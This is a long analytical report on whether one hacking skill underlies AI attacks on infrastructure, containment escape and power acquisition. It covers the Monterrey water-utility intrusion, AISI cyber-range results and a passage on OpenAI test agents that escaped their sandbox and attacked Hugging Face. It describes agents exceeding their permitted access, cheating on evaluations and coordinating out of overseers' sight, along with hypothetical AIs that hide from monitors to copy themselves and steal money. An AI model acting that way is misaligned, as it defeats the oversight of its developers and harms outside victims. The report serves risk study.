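# Hacking skill as a common source of catastrophic harm, containment escape and power acquisition by AI

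## How intrusion works, and why it could serve three ends

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems and to carry an intrusion through to a goal. Human hackers have had it for decades, and AI systems built on large language models have gained much of it in the last few years. An AI system with this capability could attack critical infrastructure, such as a water supply or a power grid. It could also leave the environment in which its developer runs it, or copy itself elsewhere. And it could steal money and computing power. Much the same skill seems to underlie all three dangers, though discussions of AI risk often treat them as separate, with separate tests and safeguards.

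How far one skill serves all three ends became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier concludes from the episode that attempts at control are futile. If one skill serves all three ends, a developer who tests for it has largely tested for all of them, but a lapse in guarding it makes all three possible at once. If the ends need different skills, or if one becomes possible years before the others, people could watch for each danger separately and treat the earliest as a warning.

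### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour called ATT&CK. It currently groups their actions under 15 goals, from gathering information to destroying data. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, condensed an older list of 14 goals into five phases. For most purposes, six stages are enough: reconnaissance, first access, privilege escalation, lateral movement, keeping access, and acting on the goal.

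Tarn Engineering is an invented firm with 200 staff and one office network. It runs a pump station for a nearby town, keeps the AI model it adapts for customers on a server in its office, and pays its suppliers from a bank account. An intruder is after the pump station, the model or the bank account. For now, it doesn't matter which, or whether the intruder is a person or an AI system.

The intruder starts by gathering information about Tarn. Its website names the head of accounts, a job advertisement mentions the software that staff use to work from home, and a check from outside the network shows which version of that software is running. Hamin and Scott count all of this as reconnaissance, which includes collecting names, email addresses, software versions, network addresses and open ports (the numbered points at which a computer accepts connections).

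Intruders commonly get first access through a software flaw or a credential. If the remote-working software has a flaw, the intruder may have an exploit for it, which is code or a sequence of actions that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. A flaw is called a zero-day if the software's maker does not know of it and so has not fixed it. A credential is a password, key or token that proves a user's identity to a computer system. Suppose a clerk at Tarn uses the same password at work and on a shopping site, and thieves have already stolen the site's database. An intruder who finds the password there can log in to Tarn. This takes far less skill than finding a zero-day, so an AI system that enters with an exposed password has demonstrated less skill, even if it then does the same damage.

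The clerk's account opens only a mailbox and two shared folders. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system than one started with. MITRE notes that intruders can often enter and explore with few rights but need more to achieve their aims, and that they usually get them through weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. At Tarn, an administrator once left a password in one of those shared folders. The rights an intruder needs depend on the target. CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a reference page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives examples of elevated access that include full control of a machine and an ordinary user account with access to one specific system. An intruder who wants Tarn's money may not need administrator rights, because the account of whoever approves payments is enough.

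With better rights, the intruder moves from the clerk's computer to the file server, and from there to the IT staff's machines. Going from one compromised machine to others on the same or a connected network is called lateral movement. At some point the intruder also sets up a way back in, for instance by creating a new account, so that a changed password does not lock them out. MITRE calls this persistence. The intruder hides throughout, which MITRE's current list divides into blending in with normal activity and breaking security tools so that the defenders can no longer see or trust what is happening.

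Real intrusions are less orderly than this. O'Reilly's *The Adversary’s Modus Operandi*, a textbook chapter on ATT&CK, points out that the order changes with the target and with the attacker's skills and resources, which is why the catalogue prescribes none. An intruder may repeat the cycle of exploring, escalating and moving several times, or a single powerful credential may make half the stages unnecessary.

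"Can it hack?" is therefore a poor question to ask of an AI system, which is why Hamin and Scott split hacking into phases. Their results differed by phase. In early 2024, they found AI most useful for social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access. They saw little sign that language models were better than existing tools at discovering flaws, and they found no evidence that a model could complete several phases without human help. Those last two findings are now out of date, but the method of checking which phases the AI system completed by itself still works.

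### One intrusion, several endings

By now the intruder has administrator rights, access to several of Tarn's machines and a way back in. None of the steps so far depended on the purpose of the intrusion.

Suppose the intruder's target is the pump station. Computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and generators, are called operational technology, as distinct from the information technology of an office. The intruder looks for a connection from the office network to the pump controls, crosses it if there is one, and sends commands. This differs from an intrusion aimed at a file almost entirely in the last stage. MITRE has a separate matrix for industrial control systems, and according to a comparison by the security company Palo Alto Networks, it shares most of its goals with the office version, including first access, persistence, privilege escalation,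 discovery and lateral movement. Two of the industrial goals have no counterpart in the office version: inhibiting the response function, which means keeping safety systems and operators from reacting to a dangerous state, and impairing process control, which means making the physical process itself go wrong. The last stage is therefore longer for a pump station than for a file, and it also requires knowledge of waterworks, such as which valve matters, how fast the tank drains and what the person on duty would notice.

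If the goal is the AI model, the last stage is to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They are stored as a file, though often a very large one. The intruder finds the file, copies it and sends it out of the network, steps that MITRE classifies as collection and exfiltration. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, but the hardware has to come from somewhere else.

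If the goal is money, the intruder uses the account that approves payments to approve one. It also needs an account to receive the payment and a way to use the money before the bank takes it back, and skill at hacking Tarn's network provides neither. Tarn's servers are valuable too, because the intruder can run its own programs on them. Taking the money and using the servers are both forms of power acquisition, which means gaining money, computing power or control of systems without authorisation.

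Under that definition, every successful intrusion is already a small acquisition of power, because anyone who takes over a machine at Tarn has gained control of a system without authorisation. The three ends therefore overlap at the edges, and a claim that they are separable has to allow for cases that fall under two of them. Whether the control lasts and grows matters more for power acquisition than the initial takeover does.

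Now suppose that the intruder is the model in the back room instead of someone outside. Tarn runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree* describes the sandbox in a recent case as the restricted environment that prevented an agent from accessing the internet. Containment escape happens when an AI system reaches systems or networks that its sandbox was meant to close off, or copies itself out of its developer's control. The stages of intrusion are the same, but they start inside the sandbox. Reconnaissance means exploring the sandbox, and first access means getting into the first machine outside it.

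Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for sandboxing software that would protect against cyberattacks from within the container, as well as information leakage and social engineering. A model that used social engineering might escape without any hacking, by persuading someone to let it out.

Containment escape covers two acts, one more serious than the other. A model may reach the internet while still running on Tarn's server, where somebody can switch it off. It may also copy its weights to a machine elsewhere and run there, out of Tarn's reach. For that, it also needs somewhere to put the weights and hardware that can run them.

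### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the three ends together in *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 6 describes six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, lists the uses of hacking as stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control. Social manipulation could also help an AI escape, and economic productivity could also bring in money, but only hacking serves all of these purposes.

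Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, which is far more than anyone needs to get into Tarn. The summary also includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought Bostrom assumed too quickly that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis suggested that a supercomputer might be to humans what an elephant is to a mouse. Similarly, a system could be superb at hacking and still achieve little because it lacks a bank account, hardware, or an understanding of pumps.

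*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a later critique, compares Bostrom's superpowers with his instrumental values, which are things useful to an agent whatever its final goal, and finds that some of them match closely. Intelligence amplification, for example, corresponds to cognitive enhancement. Hacking has no obvious counterpart among the values, but it is a plausible means to two of them, self-preservation and resource acquisition. That gives some reason to expect a sufficiently capable and badly aligned AI to try to escape and gather resources without anyone telling it to. It gives much less reason to expect such an AI to ruin a water supply, which is rarely useful to an agent with some other goal. People seem more likely to be behind attacks on infrastructure. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, locate the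 danger in autonomous cyber agents that armed forces build as weapons for such attacks.

An AI that escapes containment by hacking might then use the same skill to acquire power. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a hypothetical programming assistant whose developers train it on human judgements of its code and give it internet access so that it can look things up. It comes to pursue a goal they did not intend, getting people to click "merge", the button that accepts its changes. It also learns that researchers monitor it and would shut it down if it behaved catastrophically. When it is confident of not being noticed, it hacks into other computers to run illicit copies of itself, and the copies then hack into financial systems and steal billions of dollars.

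The policy writers Hamin and Scott observed that hacking would likely be "a key stepping-stone" for an intelligent system to escape its creator's limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and uses North Korea, which has taken billions through intrusions and cryptocurrency theft, as a real-life model. In its scenario, one person releases a capable agent without safeguards, and a sufficiently advanced AI could then do as North Korea has done, at scale. It could spread copies of itself across scattered datacentres, divert funds to more ambitious projects, and break into cameras and private messages for material to blackmail its opponents. North Korea's thefts show that the method is profitable for a state with people, territory and patience, but *Superintelligence Strategy* has to assume that it would also be profitable for a program with none of these.

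### Three ways in which the dangers might be separable

Many lists of dangerous capabilities separate hacking from gaining resources and from self-replication. A table in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) does this with offensive cyber, which it defines as discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it also shows how one capability can lead to another. An agent with cryptocurrency could buy stolen credentials, zero-day exploits and the services of hackers, as well as virtual machines to run copies of itself. Intrusion could also bring the agent more money.

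The claim that the dangers are separable could mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

It could mean that they are separable in skill, so that a system could do one of the three things without being able to do the others. A system that reliably succeeds at one end but fails a fair attempt at another because it lacks some ability would be good evidence for this. For example, it might take over Tarn's office network every time but never understand the pump controls. A single general-purpose model that managed all three without special training would be evidence against it. Some failures are not evidence either way. A system that nobody asked to steal money may well be able to, and a system that got into a badly defended utility but not into a bank may have failed because the bank had better defences.

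The skill version is hard to settle for two reasons. First, an AI may be able to use some skills to gain others. *Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's remark that an AI with some narrow abilities, such as AI research, could use them to produce abilities it lacks. Second, an AI that could not hack at all might still gather resources. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists hacking as one way for an AI to get computing power, alongside buying, renting and manufacturing. Kaj Sotala allows for both possibilities in a book chapter on disjunctive scenarios of catastrophic AI risk (scenarios any one of which would be enough for disaster). He argues that certain crucial capabilities could bring catastrophe well short of superintelligence, and he treats the routes by which an AI becomes dangerously capable separately from how it might acquire autonomy.

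The three abilities are separable in time if one arrives well before the others and so gives warning. "Well before" has to mean long enough for someone to act, which may be weeks for a laboratory changing its test setup but years for a water utility replacing equipment. Evidence for separability would be dated results in which model after model achieves one end while the others stay out of reach. If a single generation of models gained all three abilities within a few months, there would be almost no warning. Dates need care, though, because the first demonstration of an ability is often the first time that anyone tested for it.

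If models become able to serve one of the three ends before another, the ends must differ in what they require. But even quite distinct abilities could appear in the same release if a general improvement in the model strengthens them all.

The dangers are separable in control if measures can prevent one and leave the others untouched. This could be true even if the same skill underlies them all. Tarn could fit its pumps with hand controls that no computer can override, cap the amount of data that leaves the server holding the weights, and require a second person to approve large payments by telephone. Each of these measures blocks one danger and does nothing about the others. Other measures act earlier, such as restricting who may use a model or adding a cyber classifier, a filter that detects and blocks requests or outputs related to hacking. Such a filter could protect the town, the model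 and the bank account together, but all three lose that protection if someone gets past it.

Cases in which a measure aimed at one end prevented only that end would support separability in control, the idea that each end can be controlled separately. The evidence would count against this idea if only a general barrier to intrusion worked in case after case, or if the same intruder could get past the specific barriers by the same means.

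### Four questions to ask of each case

Incidents, experiments and forecasts differ so much that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions.

- Which intrusion skills did the system use? The stages above supply the answer. Logging in with an exposed password and discovering a zero-day both count as first access, but they are very different achievements.
- What else did it need? This covers everything that hacking does not supply, such as hardware, money, knowledge of the physical equipment, a careless human, or a connection that somebody left open.
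- Who or what set the aim? If people directed the system to do harm, the case is misuse. If the system acted against its developer's or operator's intent in ways they could not readily stop, it is loss of control. There is also a good deal of territory in between, for example when a person sets a legitimate task and the system picks intrusion as the way to do it.
- Where did it stop, and why there? An intruder that lacked the skill for the next stage may have it in the next model. One that met a working defence has shown that the defence works, at least against that intruder. In an experiment the attempt may have ended only because the simulated network did, and then nobody knows how much further it would have gone.

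## Attacks on critical infrastructure: a Mexican water utility and two simulated networks

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. Two families of commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, carried out much of the attack. The attacker seems to have wanted data, but Claude found a possible way to the water controls and tried to get in.

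The intrusion was part of a larger campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit Security uncovered the campaign in late February, when it recovered a large collection of material from the intrusions. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Gambit counted nine affected government agencies, thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of millions of stolen citizen records. Gambit attributes all of it to one attacker, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'*. The scale is disputed, and SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, also examined the water utility intrusion in *AI in the Breach*. At Gambit's request, it analysed more than 350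 of the recovered files, most of them malicious AI-generated scripts.

### How the intruder reached the edge of the water controls

Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and repaired the tools, while the GPT models processed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line Python program that it named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". The program's 49 modules covered most stages of an intrusion into an office network, including exploring the network, collecting credentials, escalating privileges and moving laterally. All the modules used publicly available techniques, and Dragos was more struck by how quickly Claude worked. It built tools in hours that would traditionally take days or weeks, and it turned a basic version of a second program, for controlling compromised machines, into a professional one within two days.

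The attacker had asked Claude for a broad survey of the office network. On one internal server, Claude found an industrial gateway, which passes data between operational technology and office computers and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* treats it as crucial that nobody had asked Claude to look for such systems. Claude recognised the gateway, judged it valuable because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. It noticed that a single password protected the page, consulted the vendor's documentation, and ran two rounds of automated login attempts with likely passwords, all of which failed.

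The attacker then went back to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence of access to any control system. The attacker seems to have obtained mostly paperwork from the utility. The security company SOCRadar lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bid records as reportedly exposed.

Dragos concluded that AI made operational technology more visible to an intruder already inside an office network but provided no new capability for attacking industrial systems.

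The evidence that AI makes industrial systems more visible to attackers is fairly direct. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of such systems, yet Claude identified the gateway within hours of gaining access to the office network. A human intruder could also have looked up the gateway's name, but one hunting for government records would have had little reason to investigate an unfamiliar server, and mapping a network by hand usually takes considerably longer. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from the American water sector's WaterISAC, argues that AI widens the pool of people who can attack water controls and shortens the time a utility has to react.

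The conclusion about industrial capability is narrow because the attempt ended at a login page and Claude never reached any pump controls. Monterrey shows that Claude supplied no new industrial capability in that attack, but not whether it could have done so. Dragos has wider grounds for scepticism, because it investigates industrial intrusions and, when it reported in May 2026, saw no sign of adversaries using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. That observation covers only how attackers used the models they had then.

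This was misuse, since a person chose the victim and directed the theft, but Claude suggested targeting the gateway. An attacker with no interest in water could reach the controls of a pumping station because a model suggested it. At Monterrey, a password that Claude could not guess prevented this, but that is a weak defence. Dragos expects prevention alone to become less effective and recommends also monitoring inside industrial networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, but its advice seems sound, because anyone watching an industrial gateway could easily spot a large wave of failed logins.

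### The same skills in an espionage campaign

Claude had done similar work a few months earlier in an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. Anthropic labelled the group behind it GTG-1002 and attributed it, with high confidence, to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Its operators chose the targets and told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing. Claude then explored networks, found weaknesses, collected credentials, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data, which Anthropic estimated was 80 to 90% of the work. People made a few decisions, such as approving the move from exploring a network to attacking it, and had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have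 credentials that did not work.

Anthropic reported theft of information and no sabotage. Some of the targets made chemicals, and an intruder at a chemical plant may be able to do physical harm. But the attackers wanted information, so the lack of damage is very weak evidence about what they, or Claude, could have done to a plant.

### What physical damage requires

If one of the passwords at Monterrey had worked, the attacker would have had access to a web page with readings from the water system and perhaps some means of sending commands. Ruining the water supply would still have required much more.

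An attacker who wants to cause serious damage has to understand the physical process, as the intruder at Tarn's pump station would. Much of that knowledge is in old drawings and the staff's memories, and it differs between sites.

To control the equipment, the attacker must also be able to send commands that reach the pump and that it responds to. Some gateways only pass readings outwards, so commands can't get in through them, and staff can often switch a machine to manual operation so that it stops responding to remote commands.

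Industrial equipment also has safety devices to guard against accidents. For example, a float switch stops the pump when a tank is full, and a relay disconnects an overloaded power line. An intruder who ignores these devices will often cause only a shutdown. To destroy equipment, the intruder usually has to defeat them first, and some are purely mechanical, so they can't be hacked.

The attack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015 is a useful comparison. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information published a detailed account in 2016. The attackers, whom US prosecutors later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, entered the office networks of three regional power distributors through malicious email attachments. They spent months inside, collecting credentials, using them to get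 into the control networks, and learning to operate the distributors' control software. On the day of the attack, they opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut off some 225,000 customers. They had also prepared to slow the recovery by disabling equipment that carried commands to the substations, wiping computers and jamming a telephone line for customers. The distributors sent crews to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

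So a state's hacking team, with months of preparation and full use of the operators' screens, caused an outage of a few hours and left the lines and transformers intact. Opening a breaker takes little knowledge of physics. Most of the effort went into gaining access, learning the software and hindering repairs. At Monterrey, the attacker had done the office-network part of this work and found an entry point to the control systems, but had not begun any of the work beyond it.

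Some targets are easier to attack than a power grid. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions that hackers in France recently manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems, spoiling food and starting fires. A supermarket freezer presumably has fewer safeguards than a grid and fewer people monitoring it.

AI might also supply some of the knowledge that an attacker lacks. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems and had them plan attacks. Three leading commercial models produced what Frenos judged to be workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). But the plans sometimes left out critical operational steps or assumed access that the models did not have. The attackers in Ukraine spent months gaining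 access and working out such steps, so a plan judged workable may still leave out most of the work of an attack.

### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has models plan and carry out attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for the models to find.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's office network. It has four subnets, or separate parts of the network, and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Decoder explains that the model starts with a connection to the network but no credentials. To steal data from a protected internal database, it must complete 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about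 20 hours. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That many tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. According to The Decoder, it has seven steps, and the early ones take place on ordinary office IT systems. AISI's posts on the scores don't include how long a human would need to complete Cooling Tower, so its difficulty is hard to compare with that of The Last Ones.

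Neither range has active defenders or security software, and neither penalizes a model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also deliberately built a route through The Last Ones for the model to find. A good score therefore means that a model can take over a small, badly defended network once it has been given access. Monterrey's office network may not have been much better defended, but Ukraine's distributors had staff in the control room.

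Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts. In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

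In April, only one model that AISI had tested could finish this range, and Anthropic controlled access to it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that by the summer the best models finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, finished it in 1 of 10, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so other people can now run Kimi K3 on their own hardware.

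### What the scores imply for each step

Over 32 steps, small gains add up. Suppose that the steps are independent and equally hard, so that the model gets past each one with the same probability p. It then finishes the range with probability p³². If it finishes 3 of 10 attempts,

p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963,

or about 96.3% per step. Finishing 6 of 10 gives 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984, or about 98.4%. Between April and May, then, the chance of failing at any given step would have dropped from 3.7% to 1.6%, and the number of completed attacks doubled. At 90% per step a model would finish only about 3% of its attempts, and at 99% about 72%. A model that almost never completes an attack may therefore be a modest improvement away from one that usually does, which is bad news for anyone who hopes to use completed attacks as an early warning.

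The assumption is crude. The steps are checkpoints that the designers placed along the route, so there was little reason to expect them to be equally difficult, and AISI's own figures fit the assumption badly. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success and the first failure ended the attempt, the model would complete about 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, compared with about 12 under the formula. Seven attempts are few, but the pattern suggests easy steps early on and some hard ones later. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed similarly to Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which also suggests a hard step.

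The steps are also not independent. A powerful credential that the model finds early can make several later steps easy, while a gap in its knowledge may stop it at the same point in every attempt. The model can retry a step until its budget runs out, so 96.3% is not its success rate on a single try.

Ten attempts are also a small sample. With 3 successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which implies a success rate of about 92% to 98.7% per step. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a completed task may not always show the skill it was designed to test.

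### Whether industrial skill lags behind office skill

In April, Mythos Preview completed the office range three times but never completed the industrial one, Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office-type part of Cooling Tower, and AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking operational technology. GPT-5.5 failed in the same part, according to The Decoder. As at Monterrey, the attempts ended before the model gained access to any industrial equipment.

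About a month later, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the latest result available for the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports this result and the same checkpoint's 6 of 10 on The Last Ones. The difference is only weak evidence that Cooling Tower is harder for the model. If the two ranges were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37).

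Success rates per step are weak evidence of a lag, because one step in Cooling Tower may contain as much work as several in The Last Ones. By the formula used above, 3 successes in 10 attempts over Cooling Tower's seven steps imply a rate of about 84% per step, far below the 98.4% for the office range.

The better evidence is that a general-purpose model completed the industrial range. Without industrial skill, it would have got through the office part and then stuck at the controls every time. AISI does not say where the other seven attempts ended, so the model may still have a weakness with the controls. But the first completion of Cooling Tower came about a month after AISI reported the first completion of The Last Ones, which is far too little warning for a water utility.

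However, physical damage requires more than skill with control systems. A seven-step simulation with no human operators is much easier to attack than three Ukrainian power companies were. A model may learn to operate industrial software about as quickly as it learns to move through an office network and still not know how a particular town's water system behaves, and some of that knowledge isn't on any computer. Any lag between breaking into an office and wrecking a pumping station is more likely to come from the site and its safety devices than from a lack of hacking skill.

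### Longer tasks and a harder network

AISI also tracks progress with a large set of narrower tasks that test particular skills, such as finding a weakness in a website. It timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and estimated the time for the others. It then calculates the length of task, measured in the time a human expert needs, that each model can complete 80% of the time. This length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

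In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is almost threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate, measured since late 2024, was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar measurements on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

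Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's trend. It is hard to tell how far above, because the tasks had become too easy. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI left open whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The strongest models are usually available only through their developers, who can monitor and block what users do with them. In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the strongest models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might take longer to match the recent jumps in capability. Kimi K3 then finished The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so, though much less reliably.

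By then, simple ranges no longer distinguished the best models from one another. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that realistic tests now probably need human defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. AISI has partly met this need with a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

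The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

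They were also lucky that a misconfigured router let them reach protected services without first taking over the machines on the outside. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and although security software was running, nobody was there to respond to its alerts. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets or human guidance could improve it. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is more cautious. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

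Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate evaluation, supports some of that caution. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater stealth therefore does not seem to explain why GPT-6 Astra can solve Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol cannot, and watchful defenders may still have a good chance of catching GPT-6 Astra.

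Zero Energy contains no pumps or generators, but it bears on how an attacker could get into a water utility's network. The attack at Monterrey and the first attempts at Cooling Tower stopped at obstacles in ordinary computer systems, which the newest models are much better at getting past. If a utility can no longer count on its office network to stop an intruder, it has to rely on monitoring, on the separation between that network and the controls, and on staff who can run the pumps by hand.

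## Breaking out of a test environment: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

The attacker at Monterrey was a person using AI models, but in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, without anyone telling them to. An agent here is a single run of a model that has tools, such as a command line, and works through a task by itself. These agents were taking a test of hacking skill inside a sandbox. They escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

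At first the public learned little about how this had happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on the company in July, when its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. Two long accounts followed on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and an investigation by three outside researchers. The outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did, and why, from their messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

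### The test and its one open door

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in real software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent must attack a target program through a specific flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI runs tests like this before it releases a model, to find out how capable the model is and which safeguards it needs.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the cyber classifiers it uses in its products. The agents also ran without the products' instructions to stay within bounds, and without the second model that can review risky actions before they happen. This is reasonable for a measurement, but it left OpenAI relying on the sandbox for protection that several safeguards normally provide together.

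The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. But the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and passed them on. The agents could therefore reach a machine with internet access, and many of them shared the same credential for it.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attacking agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. This model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% or so ran GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which is publicly available in a more restricted form.

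Many of the tasks could only be solved by cheating, and OpenAI had given them to very persistent agents, some with enough budget to run for days. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

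### Two months of warnings

The behaviour behind the attack had appeared in training and in earlier tests. The technical report gives the dates:

- On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task needed online documents that it couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory connect to the internet on its behalf and failed.
- On 12 May, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.
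- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory. At around that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.
- On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found an unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to gain administrator rights.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and the people on call advised that the test could continue.
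- On 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. The next day, staff discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it.

OpenAI then rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the flaw it knew about, removed the shared credential from new runs and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The rebuild also erased the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July.

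According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand in early July that the agents had been using a message board or why it mattered. But one team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had linked it to ExploitGym in June. OpenAI had most of the facts, but nobody had put them together. The repair addressed a faulty piece of software but not the agents' tendency to look for such faults, which they had learned in training. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

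### A message board for 1,200 agents

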